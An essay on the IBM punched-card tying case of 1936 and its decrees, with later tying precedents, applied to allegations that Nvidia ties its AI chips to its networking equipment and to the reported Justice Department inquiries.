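# IBM's 1936 punched-card ruling and the terms that AI chip and cloud vendors attach to compute

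## IBM's card leases and the court orders against them

In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that IBM broke the antitrust laws by leasing its tabulating machines only to customers who agreed to use IBM's own cards in them. Before computers, large offices relied on these machines to sort and add up records that clerks had punched as holes in paper cards. The Court added that IBM could require cards to meet a technical specification, whoever had made them.

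Vendors also attach conditions to compute, the processing capacity that companies buy as chips and servers or rent through a cloud service to train and run AI models. Some conditions concern the networking equipment, software or services that the customer takes with the compute, and others concern what the customer may do with it. How far the card case counts against such terms depends on what the courts forbade IBM to do in 1935 and 1936, what they did not forbid, and what IBM agreed to give up in a later settlement.

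Lawyers call IBM's practice tying. A seller ties when it supplies one product (the tying product, here the machine) only if the customer also takes a second (the tied product, here the card) from the same seller, or agrees not to take it from a rival. A tie is a purchase condition because it restricts where the customer gets another product. A use condition restricts how, where or for whom the customer may use the product itself. IBM's lease had both, but the government challenged only the purchase condition.

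The government relied on Section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which makes it unlawful to lease or sell machinery, supplies or other commodities, "whether patented or unpatented", on the "condition, agreement or understanding" that the customer "shall not use or deal in" a competitor's goods. The ban applies where the effect "may be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly". Because of the words "may be", the government does not have to prove that competition has already suffered. The section also covers prices, discounts and rebates that depend on such a condition, so a seller who charges more to customers who use competitors' goods may fall under it. It covers only commodities, so services come under the more general Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade and monopolization.

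### How the machines read a card

IBM's system consisted of a punch, a sorter and a tabulator. IBM and the government agreed on a long statement of how these machines worked, and the trial judge, Woolsey (1935), reproduced it almost in full in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*.

A clerk first used the punch to make holes in a blank card, on which each position stood for a number or other information. IBM sold cards in two main formats, one with 45 columns and round holes and one with 80 columns and rectangular holes. By 1935 the 80-column card made up 72% of its card sales. The sorter divided the punched cards into groups at 300 to 400 cards a minute, using electrical contact through a hole in a chosen position to decide where each card went. The tabulator then did the adding and recording at about 150 cards a minute.

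Inside the tabulator, each card passed over a set of small electrical brushes. Paper does not conduct electricity, so a circuit closed only where a brush met a hole, and the current then worked the counting and recording parts. The card moved in step with the machine's circuit breakers, so a hole's value depended on when it closed the circuit. A hole slightly ahead of or behind its proper place closed the circuit at the wrong moment and could produce a wrong figure.

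A card that was too large jammed the machine. One that was too small, or that the manufacturer had cut at a slight angle, brought its holes under the wrong brushes. A metal plate with a ridge of five thousandths of an inch pushed the cards off the stack one by one. If a card was too thin, the plate could push down two together, and a thick or uneven card could crumple. An operator could adjust the machine, within narrow limits, for a batch of thicker or thinner cards, but not for a mixed batch.

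Carbon spots were a subtler problem. Carbon conducts electricity, so current could pass through a speck in the paper as it would through a hole, and the machine would sort the card wrongly or register a figure that nobody had punched. Unlike a jam, which stopped the work, a false contact might go into the accounts unnoticed. To guard against this, IBM ran all its card paper over fine electrical brushes in a device called a speck detector, which cut out or marked any place where current came through. Remington Rand, the only other company in the business, had less reason to worry about specks because its machines detected holes with small pins and did the rest by mechanical linkage.

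### The lease and the business behind it

IBM had leased its tabulators and sorters, rather than selling them, for thirty years. The only machines in the line that it sold were hand-operated punches. The ordinary commercial lease was a letter that the customer accepted. IBM kept title to the machines, and in return for monthly rent and the purchase of cards, the customer got a non-transferable licence to use them "at the place and for the work aforesaid". The licence ended at once if the customer failed to pay the rent or if anyone ran non-IBM cards through the machines. IBM could then take the machines back, and the customer still owed the full rent for the rest of the contract period.

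The restriction applied only to cards. IBM also sold carbon paper, ink, ribbon and record sheets for its machines, but customers could buy these from anyone. Unlike those supplies, tabulating cards could be used only in tabulating systems, and cards made for other purposes would not work in IBM's machines.

In 1935 IBM had 4,303 tabulating machines, 4,106 sorters and 8,412 punches in use in the United States, and 3,303 customers besides the federal government. It had 85.7% of the country's tabulating machines, and Remington Rand had nearly all the rest. IBM also made about three billion cards a year, 81% of all cards made. The Supreme Court put Remington Rand's 19% at approximately 600 million cards, though the number should be nearer 700 million based on the Court's own percentages.

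Over ten years IBM's gross receipts averaged $9,710,389 a year from machines and $3,192,700 from cards, which sold for roughly a tenth of a cent apiece. Cards therefore brought in about a quarter of the combined total. Woolsey's yearly figures for card receipts rise from $2,613,000 in 1926 to a peak of $3,947,000 in 1930, fall to $2,775,000 in 1932 and then recover, ending with $2,850,000 for the first nine months of 1935. Scaling those nine months up to a full year reproduces the Court's ten-year average exactly. IBM conceded that its profit on cards was substantial.

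### The surcharge on the government

The federal government had a better bargain than other customers, and its terms became damaging evidence against IBM. The government could already make its own cards at the Government Printing Office, and IBM let it use them in leased machines if it paid 15% more rent. The surcharge applied to every machine under the agreement, from the day the government first used or punched a card of its own until it went back to using only IBM's cards.

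Justice Stone, writing for the Supreme Court, observed that the government gained from this privilege only if it made its cards for less than 55% of what IBM charged. He did not explain how he reached this figure, but IBM's average receipts yield a number very close to it. The reconstruction below assumes that the government split its spending between machines and cards in the same proportion as IBM's customers in general.

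Fifteen per cent of $9,710,389 is $1,456,558. That is about 46% of the $3,192,700 that customers paid for cards. A customer who switched wholly to home-made cards would save the whole card bill but pay back 46% of it as extra rent, so the switch paid only if the cards cost less than the remaining 54% or so to make. In symbols, with *R* for yearly rent, *C* for the yearly card bill at IBM's prices, and *k* for the cost of home-made cards as a fraction of IBM's price, the switch pays when

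*kC* + 0.15*R* < *C*, or *k* < 1 − 0.15*R*/*C*.

With *R*/*C* at about 3.04, *k* must be below 0.544. The small gap between this and the Court's 55% looks like rounding.

The break-even point also varied by customer. An office that spent half as much on cards as on rent would have broken even at 70% of IBM's price, because the surcharge was smaller relative to its card bill. The clause let the government use its own cards but made a gradual switch costly. An office that switched only half of its cards paid the same surcharge but saved only half the card bill, so at the average ratio it would have had to make those cards for less than 9% of IBM's price to save money.

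IBM agreed before trial that the Government Printing Office had produced cards in large quantities and that they worked. According to the agreed facts, the surcharge yielded IBM "many thousands of dollars". The Court inferred that IBM's card price was well above a competent maker's cost of producing a card. That seems right if the government was acting to save money, though the facts in the case do not include the Printing Office's costs.

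### The case against the card clause

The first challenge to IBM's card requirement came on August 15, 1927, when George H. Carter, the head of the Government Printing Office, asked the Federal Trade Commission to take it up. The Commission made a preliminary investigation, heard only the machine companies, and declined to issue a complaint. On March 26, 1932, the government sued IBM and Remington Rand in the federal district court in New York. The suit also attacked a 1931 agreement in which the two companies promised to use the same kind of lease and to leave each other's card customers alone. They cancelled that agreement after the suit began, so the remaining question was whether IBM's lease by itself violated Section 3. Remington Rand consented to be bound by whatever order the court made against IBM.

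IBM's lawyers arranged for Woolsey to see the machines at work, and he watched with "astonished interest". They argued that other business machines, such as adding machines and cash registers, took their figures from a keyboard, while in IBM's system the card was the keyboard. A defect in a card, they said, might stay hidden for a long time and lead to losses for the customer and maintenance trouble for IBM. Woolsey accepted the comparison "in a certain sense" and agreed that the cards had to be close to precision instruments, but he thought the lawyers much exaggerated the difficulty of making them. The public printer had made them, and Remington Rand had long experience with its own cards. The parties had agreed that Remington Rand's cards were mechanically satisfactory in IBM's 45-column machines, though the company did not test them electrically.

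IBM argued more broadly that the clause was a reasonable way to control a part on which the machines depended. Woolsey replied that the test could not be whether the clause was reasonable to the lessor, or even to both lessor and lessee. He said the question had three dimensions because the public also had an interest, so the court had to ask whether outsiders who might sell cards to IBM's lessees had lost the chance. He thought IBM's salesmen could make the argument about quality to customers more effectively than its counsel could make it to a court. He predicted that some lessees might be disloyal at first without the clause, but would soon be "safe back in the fold".

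On appeal the Supreme Court affirmed without dissent, with Justice Roberts taking no part. Stone's short opinion first addresses the wording of the lease. Section 3 covers a condition that the lessee shall not use a competitor's goods, while IBM's lease required customers to use IBM's cards without expressly forbidding others. Stone reasoned that because the cards had no use except in the leased machines, requiring IBM's cards in those machines excluded everyone else's. A seller therefore cannot escape Section 3 by phrasing an exclusion as a requirement. Stone distinguished *FTC v. Sinclair*, in which a supplier leased petrol pumps for use only with its own brand, because the retailers there remained free to buy and sell rival petrol.

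Stone then considered the clause's effect on competition. He pointed to the three billion cards, the 81% and the profit, and concluded that the clause tended to create a monopoly and had in fact been "an important and effective step" towards one. The Court had unusually strong facts. Stone relied on two of them: the two companies that made all the machines available for commercial use both tied cards to their machines, and they had agreed not to compete for each other's card customers. An independent card maker therefore had practically nobody to sell to. Foreclosure, the shutting out of rivals from a market, was close to total, and Stone did not say how small a share of the market would have been too small to matter.

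IBM next offered to prove that it owned patents on the cards, and on the cards in combination with the machines. It argued that a lease condition could not unlawfully extend its monopoly if those patents already gave it the right to make and sell the cards. Stone noted that the patents appeared to cover only punched cards, while IBM mostly sold blank ones, so selling a blank could at most contribute to infringement by the person who punched it. But he rested the decision instead on the statute's words "whether patented or unpatented". When Congress drafted them, it knew that the Supreme Court had let the owner of a patented machine tie unpatented supplies to it in *Henry v. A. B. Dick Co.*, and the Senate debates showed as much concern about a lessor who tied one patented article to another.

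Stone also gave a practical reason. If a patent on the tied product were a defence, a lessor could either keep rivals out by contract without ever having to defend the patent in court, or force a court to examine the patent in every tying case. That examination would usually not produce a binding result, since infringement would not be the issue. The Court therefore judges the clause as though the machine and its parts had no patents, but the lessor can still sue for infringement.

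That left IBM's best argument, the goodwill defence, which is the claim that a seller needs a tie to protect its product's performance and its own reputation. Everybody agreed with IBM that the cards had to be almost exact in size and thickness and free of defects, that even an occasional bad card caused serious errors, and that customers would find these errors hard to trace and might blame the machine. Stone accepted this but found that it did not mean the cards had to be IBM's. IBM had agreed that others could meet the requirements and buy suitable paper from the same mills, and the government was already doing so. Stone also found no evidence that good cards would run short without the clause. He quoted an earlier case to suggest instead that a seller who needs such a restriction probably fears an equal or better product at the same or a lower price.

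According to the opinion, IBM could instead praise its own cards, warn customers of the danger of using cards that did not meet the necessary specifications, and even make its leases "conditional upon the use of cards which conform" to those specifications. Stone wrote that, as far as the evidence showed, these measures would protect IBM's goodwill without a monopoly.

Stone did not decide whether Section 3 has a goodwill exception. The statute names none, and he reasoned that "even if we are free" to make one, it would not cover a condition whose real benefit to the lessor was the removal of competition. He rejected IBM's goodwill defense because there was no proof that IBM could not protect its reputation by milder means. The Court did not consider a seller who could show that no specification would protect its reputation, and such a seller would have at least some room to argue for an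 exception.

### What the courts did not decide

Both versions of the lease that Woolsey quoted allowed the customer to use the machines only at the stated place and for the stated work. Neither he nor the Supreme Court commented on this restriction, and the government had not asked for a ruling on it. The government's case concerned the sale of cards, and the restriction took no sales from rival card makers. The courts' silence may suggest that nobody in 1936 thought such a term raised a problem under Section 3, but it is not a holding that the term was lawful.

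The IBM case did not settle whether a lessor could require lessees to buy machine parts from it, because the disputed clause concerned only cards. A footnote in Stone's opinion mentions an earlier suit against the United Shoe Machinery Company, in which the district court had upheld a tying clause to the extent that it required lessees to buy supplies and parts of the leased machines from the lessor. The government did not seek review of that finding. Stone cited the decision among several from lower courts, beside the remark about whether the Court was free to make an exception to Section 3, and neither approved nor rejected it.

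The Court also said little about the surcharge as a separate violation and mentioned it as evidence of IBM's prices. The ban on the surcharge comes from the trial court's order.

### The decree of December 1935

Woolsey signed that order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *United States vs. International Business Machines Corporation, et al*, on December 26, 1935. It voided the clauses that required lessees to use only IBM's cards and those that raised the rent of lessees who did not. It also permanently barred IBM from requiring customers to use its cards under any contract of sale, lease, rental or licence, from lowering rent or waiving a charge on condition that a customer bought its cards, and from charging more because a customer used someone else's. The order also covered service charges, so IBM could not offer free maintenance in return for buying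 its cards. IBM had six months to cancel the clauses in its existing leases and to tell every user in writing.

Because the 1935 decree forbade both discounts and surcharges, IBM could not use its prices to push customers toward its own cards. The ban went further than the facts required, since the government was the only customer known to have paid a surcharge and nobody had accused IBM of giving a loyalty discount. But a discount for buying IBM's cards and a surcharge for not buying them have the same effect if IBM adjusts the base rent, and Section 3 mentions both prices and discounts. The decree did not restrict card specifications, which left IBM the freedom that the Supreme Court would describe four months later.

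### The consent decree of 1956

The government filed a new suit against IBM under the Sherman Act on January 21, 1952. According to IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines*, a booklet the company issued to employees in 1975, the main charges were that IBM had monopolized the tabulating machine business by refusing to sell its machines, tying up patents and know-how, and holding back the growth of rival card makers, independent service bureaus and a market in used machines. The government asked the court to make IBM give up its card business and service bureaus. IBM denied the charges, and the two sides settled after long negotiations.

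The settlement was a consent decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), which Judge Edelstein entered in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on January 25 of that year. The parties agreed to it "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law", and without any admission by either. Unlike the lease terms in the 1936 opinion, the practices it ended were never found unlawful by a court, and the decree does not bind companies that were not parties to it. Its terms are good evidence of what the government thought would loosen IBM's hold on its customers and of what IBM was willing to accept.

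The central term required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, at prices that bore a commercially reasonable relation to the lease charges. The declared purpose was that selling a machine should not be substantially more advantageous to IBM than leasing it. For ten years, IBM could not lease a standard machine for more than a year unless the customer could end the lease after the first year on three months' notice or less. For up to ten years, if the government sued over the duty to sell, IBM also had to prove that it had complied.

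Section VII dealt with IBM's control over machines in the customer's hands. Under VII(b), IBM could not require anyone who leased or bought a standard machine to disclose how they meant to use it. Under VII(d), it could not forbid customers to experiment with a machine, alter it or add attachments, or require its approval for any of these. The lease of the 1930s, by contrast, licensed a machine for a particular place and a particular kind of work. No clause of the decree expressly forbade IBM to limit the work a leased machine did, but IBM would have had trouble enforcing such a limit when it could not require customers to disclose that work.

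A proviso in VII(d) still let IBM include lease terms "reasonably designed" to prevent interference with the normal operation and maintenance of the machine, where the interference would substantially raise the cost of maintaining it. The proviso applied only to leases. If an owner altered a machine, IBM did not have to maintain it if the changes had made it impractical for IBM's ordinary repair staff to service. In both cases, IBM's permitted response depended on the cost that the customer's conduct imposed on it, not on whose attachment it was.

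Several terms limited what IBM could require its customers to buy or lease. VII(d)(1) repeated the old ban on requiring customers to use IBM's cards and added that IBM could not discriminate, directly or indirectly, against a customer who used other cards. VII(c) barred IBM from making customers who bought its machines use its repair service or buy its parts, but it did not mention lessees. XV(b), which was new, barred IBM from making the sale or lease of one standard machine conditional on the customer's taking another. A unit on a separate base counted as a separate machine even if a cable or mechanical link joined it to its neighbour in normal use. The drafters evidently foresaw an argument that connected units were one machine.

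X(a)(3) limited the card specifications that the Supreme Court had allowed IBM to set twenty years earlier. IBM could not prescribe "arbitrary, unreasonable, or unnecessary" specifications for the cards used in machines that it leased or maintained. This limit addressed the risk that a company allowed to specify card thickness could choose a thickness that only it produces. The decree left open how to tell a necessary specification from an unnecessary one.

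Section VIII concerned service bureaus, firms that processed other people's data on their machines for a fee. IBM ran such a business. The government first sought to make IBM sell it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995), but settled for a separate company that IBM could own. The new company could not use the IBM name or share employees with its parent. It had to keep its own audited accounts and set prices that reflected its costs, and IBM had to supply it with machines on the same terms as any other bureau. These rules were meant to let independent bureaus compete equally with a company whose parent made the machines they all needed, and to prevent a hidden subsidy. In 1968 the government took the view that two early time-sharing services, through which customers used a central IBM computer remotely, also belonged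 in the separate company, and IBM moved them there. In 1973 IBM transferred the company to Control Data Corporation, a rival computer maker, to settle a private antitrust suit.

The decree covered electronic computers as well as tabulating machines. In 1955 the government had told the court that without computers the decree would be "obsolete before it is operative". When IBM asked the court to end the decree in the 1990s, the U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *United States' Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) that the bans on asking about use, on controlling experiments and attachments, and on tying one machine to another still applied to IBM's computer business. The Department was willing to drop the service bureau terms, and to drop the rest for products such as personal computers, where it did not think IBM was dominant. It wanted more evidence on mainframes, where IBM's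 customers might find it too expensive to leave. In a later filing, the Department defended proposed sunset periods for the decree, arguing in part that customers were becoming less dependent on IBM.

### Whether the card market opened

The 1936 ruling was meant to let other card makers into the market. The natural measure of whether it did is IBM's share of card sales in each year from 1936 to 1956. Neither the 1956 decree nor IBM's own summary of the litigation gives these figures, so the answer has to come from less direct evidence.

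Legal historians usually cite IBM's share of the machine market. *The Arc of Monopoly* (Picker, 2019) puts IBM at 88% of the tabulating equipment market in 1932 and 90% by 1952, and concludes that the government's victory seemingly changed little in the marketplace. This is persuasive for machines. As Picker explains, ending the tie would bring competition in cards, but the machines were technical and patented, and customers' freedom to buy cheaper cards did not help anyone build a rival tabulator. The machine figures do not show what happened to cards, because IBM could have kept 90% of the machine market and lost half of the card trade.

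There are signs that IBM did not quickly lose its hold on the card market. In the 1952 suit the government still complained that IBM was restraining rival card makers, although IBM denied this and no court tried the question. The 1956 decree is perhaps better evidence. It required IBM to license its existing patents on cards and card-making machinery free of charge. For five years IBM had to offer its own type of rotary card press, up to thirty a year, to anyone who wanted to make cards and could not get a press elsewhere in reasonable time, and to offer spare card paper at cost to makers who could not find any. The decree also barred IBM from inducing paper or press suppliers to discriminate against other card makers. These terms dealt with what a new card maker would need in order to produce, rather than with what customers had promised in their leases, which suggests that by 1956 the government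 saw the obstacle on the supply side, which the 1935 decree had not addressed.

The decree also required IBM, after seven years, to dispose of any card-making capacity above 50% of the national total, unless it could first convince the court that there was substantial competition in cards or that the step was unnecessary. (Picker describes this clause as applying to tabulating equipment, but the text is about capacity to make cards.) By 1963 IBM had 51.6% of national capacity, and it sold enough presses to fall below 50%. A second test, for cards with special features such as scoring or extra printing, ended with a finding that IBM's capacity was below half at the end of 1967.

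IBM made 81% of cards in the mid-1930s and held a little over 50% of the capacity to make them in 1963. The two percentages measure different things, since a firm can have idle presses, but the fall is too large for this difference to explain. It is unclear how much of the fall came before 1956. If most of it did, the lease ruling opened the market slowly and Woolsey was wrong that customers would return to IBM. If most of it came later, the free patents and the presses were the main cause, and the ban on the card clause had been necessary but far from sufficient. The 1952 complaint and the kind of remedies chosen in 1956 favour the second account, though only moderately, because the complaint was an accusation and the remedies were negotiated.

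## The case that tying compute to a vendor's other products is unlawful

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, also sells the switches, adapters and cables that connect thousands of them into a cluster. Its critics believe it uses the chips to sell the networking equipment, much as IBM used its tabulators to sell cards. In 2024 rivals took this complaint to the U.S. Justice Department. DatacenterDynamics, citing The Information, reported that some of them told officials that customers who bought both chips and cables from Nvidia paid less for each. Others alleged that Nvidia limited how many chips customers could get unless they bought more of its other products, or that it charged more or shipped less to customers who also used AMD or Intel chips. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, reportedly feared that Nvidia would deliver its chips later if it did not buy Nvidia's cables.

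Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, calls the result a "walled garden" that steers buyers to Nvidia's own hardware (*How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History*, the institute's notice of a Bloomberg article). Bloomberg puts Nvidia's share of accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI, at about 92%, so a company building a large AI system has little choice about whose chips to buy. A maker of rival switches may then offer a better switch at a lower price and still lose the order, because buying it would mean worse terms on chips. Justice Stone condemned the card clause for this effect. Competition in chips could also suffer, because a data centre built around one vendor's network is harder to fill later with another vendor's chips.

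Cloud customers make a similar complaint about Microsoft, whose server software costs more to run on its competitors' clouds than on its own. Both groups can rely on the 1936 opinion and on the general rule against ties that the Supreme Court later developed.

### The rule after 1936

*International Salt Co. v. United States* (1947) concerned a much smaller business than IBM's. The company leased two patented machines, one that dissolved rock salt into brine and one that put salt tablets into cans of food, and required lessees to buy from it all the salt they used in the machines. In 1944 it sold about 119,000 tons of salt for these machines, worth some $500,000. Justice Jackson wrote that foreclosing competitors from "any substantial market" was unreasonable per se, and he treated these sales as substantial without asking what share of the country's salt trade they made up. Under a per se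 rule, a court condemns a practice once the plaintiff proves its elements, without the case-by-case weighing of harms and benefits that the rule of reason requires.

The lease for the brine machine let a lessee buy salt elsewhere if a competitor offered it for less and the company did not match the price. Jackson thought that this still stifled competition, because the company had priority on the business at equal prices. A modern seller that argues its customers were always free to go elsewhere, on worse terms, has to address Jackson's reasoning.

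*Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958) extended the rule against tying beyond goods. The railway had sold or leased millions of acres that Congress had granted it, on condition that buyers and tenants ship what they produced there over its lines as long as its rates were no higher than a competitor's. Neither land nor transport is a commodity, so the government sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Justice Black wrote for the Court that a tie is unlawful in itself when the seller has enough economic power over the tying product to appreciably restrain competition in the tied one, and when the tie affects a "not insubstantial" amount of commerce. Rented compute is a service, so a challenge to a tie involving it would need to rely on this case more than on Section 3.

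The Court came within one vote of giving up the per se rule in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans used only one firm of anaesthetists, and an anaesthetist outside the firm sued. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the nine Justices, kept the rule but made its elements stricter. In his account, a tie is wrongful when the seller exploits its control of one product to force buyers to take another that they did not want or might have preferred to buy elsewhere.

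Stevens also explained that whether a seller is offering one product or two depends on "the character of the demand", not on how closely the two things work together. They count as two products only if enough buyers want the second one separately to make it efficient to sell it that way. Patients and surgeons did ask for particular anaesthetists, so the hospital was selling two products, even though an anaesthetic is useless without an operation. Stevens listed IBM's machines and cards among other ties in which one product was useless without the other. The hospital still won, because about 70% of patients in the parish went to other hospitals, and a 30% share did not give it the power to force the tie on patients.

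Shortly afterwards the federal appeals court for the western states applied the rule to computers in *Digidyne Corp. v. Data General Corp.* (1984). Data General licensed RDOS, the operating system for its NOVA minicomputers, only to customers who would run it on Data General's own processors. Makers of compatible processors sued, and a jury found for them. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the appeals court restored it. Demand for the two products was separate, because some customers wanted RDOS with another company's processor. The court found that Data General had market power partly because of its copyright and partly because customers had written their own programs for RDOS and would have had to rewrite them to leave.

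The copyright half of that reasoning is weaker now. In *Illinois Tool Works Inc. v. Independent Ink, Inc.* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent on the tying product does not create a presumption of market power, and it is hard to see why a copyright would create one. The other half is stronger, because the Court had by then accepted a similar argument about customers who are locked in to a supplier.

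In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), independent repair firms sued Kodak for cutting off their supply of parts. Kodak had begun to sell spare parts for its copiers and microfilm equipment only to owners who used its repair service or did their own repairs. It argued that competition in copiers kept it from having power over parts, because customers would buy another make if it overcharged for repairs. The Court refused to end the case on that theory. Customers could not easily work out the lifetime cost of repairs when they chose a machine, and once they had paid for an expensive one, they might accept higher repair prices rather than replace it. The ruling only sent the case to trial, where the repair firms dropped the tying claim before the jury deliberated and won on monopolization. The case therefore supports the theory of lock-in better than it supports any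 particular finding of a tie.

Lower courts have drawn a fairly stable list of elements from these cases. A plaintiff must show two products with separate demand, a condition requiring buyers to take both or avoid a rival's version of the second, market power in the tying product, and a not insubstantial amount of commerce in the tied product. Some courts also require proof of harm to competition in the tied market.

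### Three of the four elements in Nvidia's case

Separate demand for networking is the easiest element to prove. Most of Nvidia's networking business came from Mellanox, which it agreed to buy in March 2019. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox*, a law firm's account of the merger review, describes Mellanox as a leading supplier of Ethernet and InfiniBand connections for servers and storage. Until the merger closed in 2020, many customers bought chips from Nvidia and networking from Mellanox as separate companies. Large customers also still design their own networks. Under Jefferson Parish, this is good evidence of separate demand. The chips' technical dependence on a fast network does not rebut it, just as the tabulator's dependence on cards did not in IBM's case. Vendors reply that a modern AI system is a single product, and they can cite one appeals court decision that applied the rule of reason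 to software platforms.

The evidence of market power also looks strong. *Here's why Nvidia's aggressive sales tactics are in the DOJ's crosshairs* (Daniel, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of advanced AI chips at roughly 90%, three times the share found insufficient in Jefferson Parish. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, creates lock-in somewhat like that in the Digidyne case, since AMD and Intel cannot use it and a company with years of CUDA code has to rework that code to leave. A defendant would contest the market definition. Google designs its own AI processors with Broadcom, and AMD has won supply deals worth billions with AI laboratories and cloud operators. Including the processors that large companies build for their own use would lower Nvidia's share, though probably not enough for a court to find that it lacks market power.

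The commerce element is easy to satisfy. Nvidia's networking revenue was about $13 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025. A tie covering 1% of that revenue would involve more than ten times the sales in International Salt, adjusted for inflation.

That leaves the condition. The reported conduct takes at least three forms, and the law treats them differently.

### Allocations, penalties and discounts

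In a shortage, the allegation that Nvidia gives customers who buy its switches more chips, or delivers them sooner, is potentially the most serious. IBM threatened to take the machine away from a customer who used other cards, whereas Nvidia would only be moving the customer back in the queue. But for a company racing to train a model, a wait of some months could cost more than any plausible saving on switches. Nvidia would say that it refused nobody, though the escape clause in International Salt suggests that a court need not accept that as a complete answer. Section 3 is a little less helpful to critics here, since it mentions prices, discounts and rebates but not quantities or delivery dates. A plaintiff would have to argue that selling extra chips on condition that the customer avoid a rival's switches is a conditional sale. That seems a fair reading, though the IBM case did not test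 it.

Charging higher prices to customers who buy AMD's or Intel's chips, or delaying their orders, is exclusive dealing rather than tying, because there is no second product. The text of Section 3 covers it if Nvidia sells chips on condition that the buyer not use a competitor's, and the clause on prices covers a surcharge on buyers who do. The per se rule for ties does not apply. Since *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961), courts have instead asked whether the arrangement forecloses competition in a substantial share of the market. For a seller with nine-tenths of the market, that share could be large even if the practice affected only some customers.

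Discounts for buying chips and networking together are the closest match to the extra rent that IBM charged the government for using its own cards, and the arithmetic is almost the same. Let *H* be a customer's chip bill and *N* its networking bill at list prices, and suppose that Nvidia takes a fraction *d* off the chips and *e* off the networking for customers who buy both. A customer who takes the network from a rival, at a fraction *k* of Nvidia's list price, saves money only when

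*H* + *kN* < (1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *e*)*N*, or *k* < 1 − *e* − *dH*/*N*.

Nvidia's real discounts are not public, so the figures here are only an illustration. If the chips list at $80 million, the network lists at $20 million and the discount is 5% on each, *k* must be below 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.75. Although Nvidia's discount is only 5%, the rival has to price its equipment 25% below Nvidia's list price to match it, because it must also make up for the discount that the customer loses on the chips. The more the chips cost relative to the network, the more a small discount on them disadvantages the rival. IBM's 15% on rent had a similarly large effect because the customer's card bill was only a third of the rent.

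Section 3 covers discounts given on condition that the buyer not use a competitor's goods. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst whom Daniel interviewed, said of such rebates, "You can't do that if you're a monopoly." The case law is less settled. In *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008), a case about monopolization under the Sherman Act, an appeals court allocated the whole discount to the product that faces competition and asked whether the resulting price was below the seller's cost. In the example, subtracting the whole $5 million discount would leave Nvidia's network priced at $15 million, which would pass if the equipment cost Nvidia $9 million to supply. This test therefore lets a seller with wide margins give quite large bundled discounts. Another appeals court, in *LePage's Inc. v. 3M* (2003), condemned bundled rebates without requiring a price below cost. The IBM decree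 banned such discounts outright, but as a remedy against a company that had already lost its case.

How much the discount covers also matters. Stone treated a requirement to use IBM's cards as a ban on all others because the cards had no use outside the machines. A discount on one cluster leaves the customer free to put a rival's switches in the next, but one that depends on the customer's networking purchases across the whole company is much closer to IBM's clause. Loans might work the same way. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that the financing Nvidia arranges to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. Offering cheap credit to buy Nvidia's chips is ordinary salesmanship, but credit that the borrower loses by buying AMD's would be a conditional rebate.

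### What would prove a condition

IBM wrote its condition into its leases, and neither side disputed what it said. The salt leases, Data General's licence and Kodak's parts policy were equally open. Nothing comparable has come to light for Nvidia, and the public evidence is mainly rivals' allegations and customers' fears. Moorhead said that all Nvidia's competitors had complained to him, but that its customers had not mentioned the tactics and had spoken only of wanting a more "balanced supply chain". Jim Keller, who runs the rival chip maker Tenstorrent, said that customers often feel pressure to buy Nvidia's networking equipment to be sure of getting its chips, but that he thought the sales tactics were legal. His view on that point carries some weight because, as a competitor, he had good reason to complain.

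Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought the case would fail. He told Daniel that chip makers have always rationed supply under agreed schedules, and that Nvidia encouraged customers to take its equipment but let the biggest of them use their own. If he is right, the largest buyers faced no absolute tie. We would still not know how Nvidia prioritized their orders, or how it treated smaller buyers with less bargaining power.

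Daniel suggests that the government would probably have to prove a tie through official contracts rather than "pressure". That is stricter than the law requires. Section 3 covers a "condition, agreement or understanding", and the Court in Tampa Electric accepted that a contract without an express exclusion can fall under it if the contract's practical effect is to prevent the use of a competitor's goods. In *United States v. Dentsply International, Inc.* (2005), a maker of artificial teeth with at least three-quarters of the market by revenue told its dealers not to take on rival lines. The dealers had no long-term contracts and could leave at any time, but the appeals court still found monopolization, because the dealers could not afford to lose Dentsply's teeth and the policy worked as well as a written promise.

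But there must still be a policy that ties chip supply to networking orders. A customer may fear getting fewer chips because of a threat, but also because of a rumour or ordinary caution towards a supplier it cannot replace. Better evidence would be a sales message offering better supply on that condition, an internal rule for counting networking orders when Nvidia allocates scarce chips, or a customer whose delivery dates slipped after it chose another company's network. Statistics could help if they compared customers who had placed similar orders at similar times, but they would also have to account for how ready each customer was to use the chips. A customer that has already bought its switches can turn on a cluster sooner, so a supplier that ships first to buyers who can use chips at once will favour such customers without imposing any condition. The best test would compare equally ready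 buyers who had bought their networks from different companies.

### The investigations of Nvidia

The Justice Department has the power to obtain this kind of evidence. Fortune's *The government is reportedly investigating Nvidia for anticompetitive practices* (2024), an Associated Press story of August 2, said the department was looking into complaints from Nvidia's rivals. A month later, King and Nylen's *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* (2024) reported that officials had moved from questionnaires to subpoenas, which oblige the recipient to answer. Nvidia replied that it had checked with the department and had received no subpoena. Both accounts may be true, since people often use "subpoena" loosely for the department's civil demands for information. Nvidia also said that it "wins on merit", that it obeys all laws and that customers can choose whatever suits them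 best.

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. On October 28, 2026, Reuters reported that officials were asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), those questions run alongside the older inquiry into how Nvidia sells its chips and whether it pressured buyers. The department and Nvidia declined to comment.

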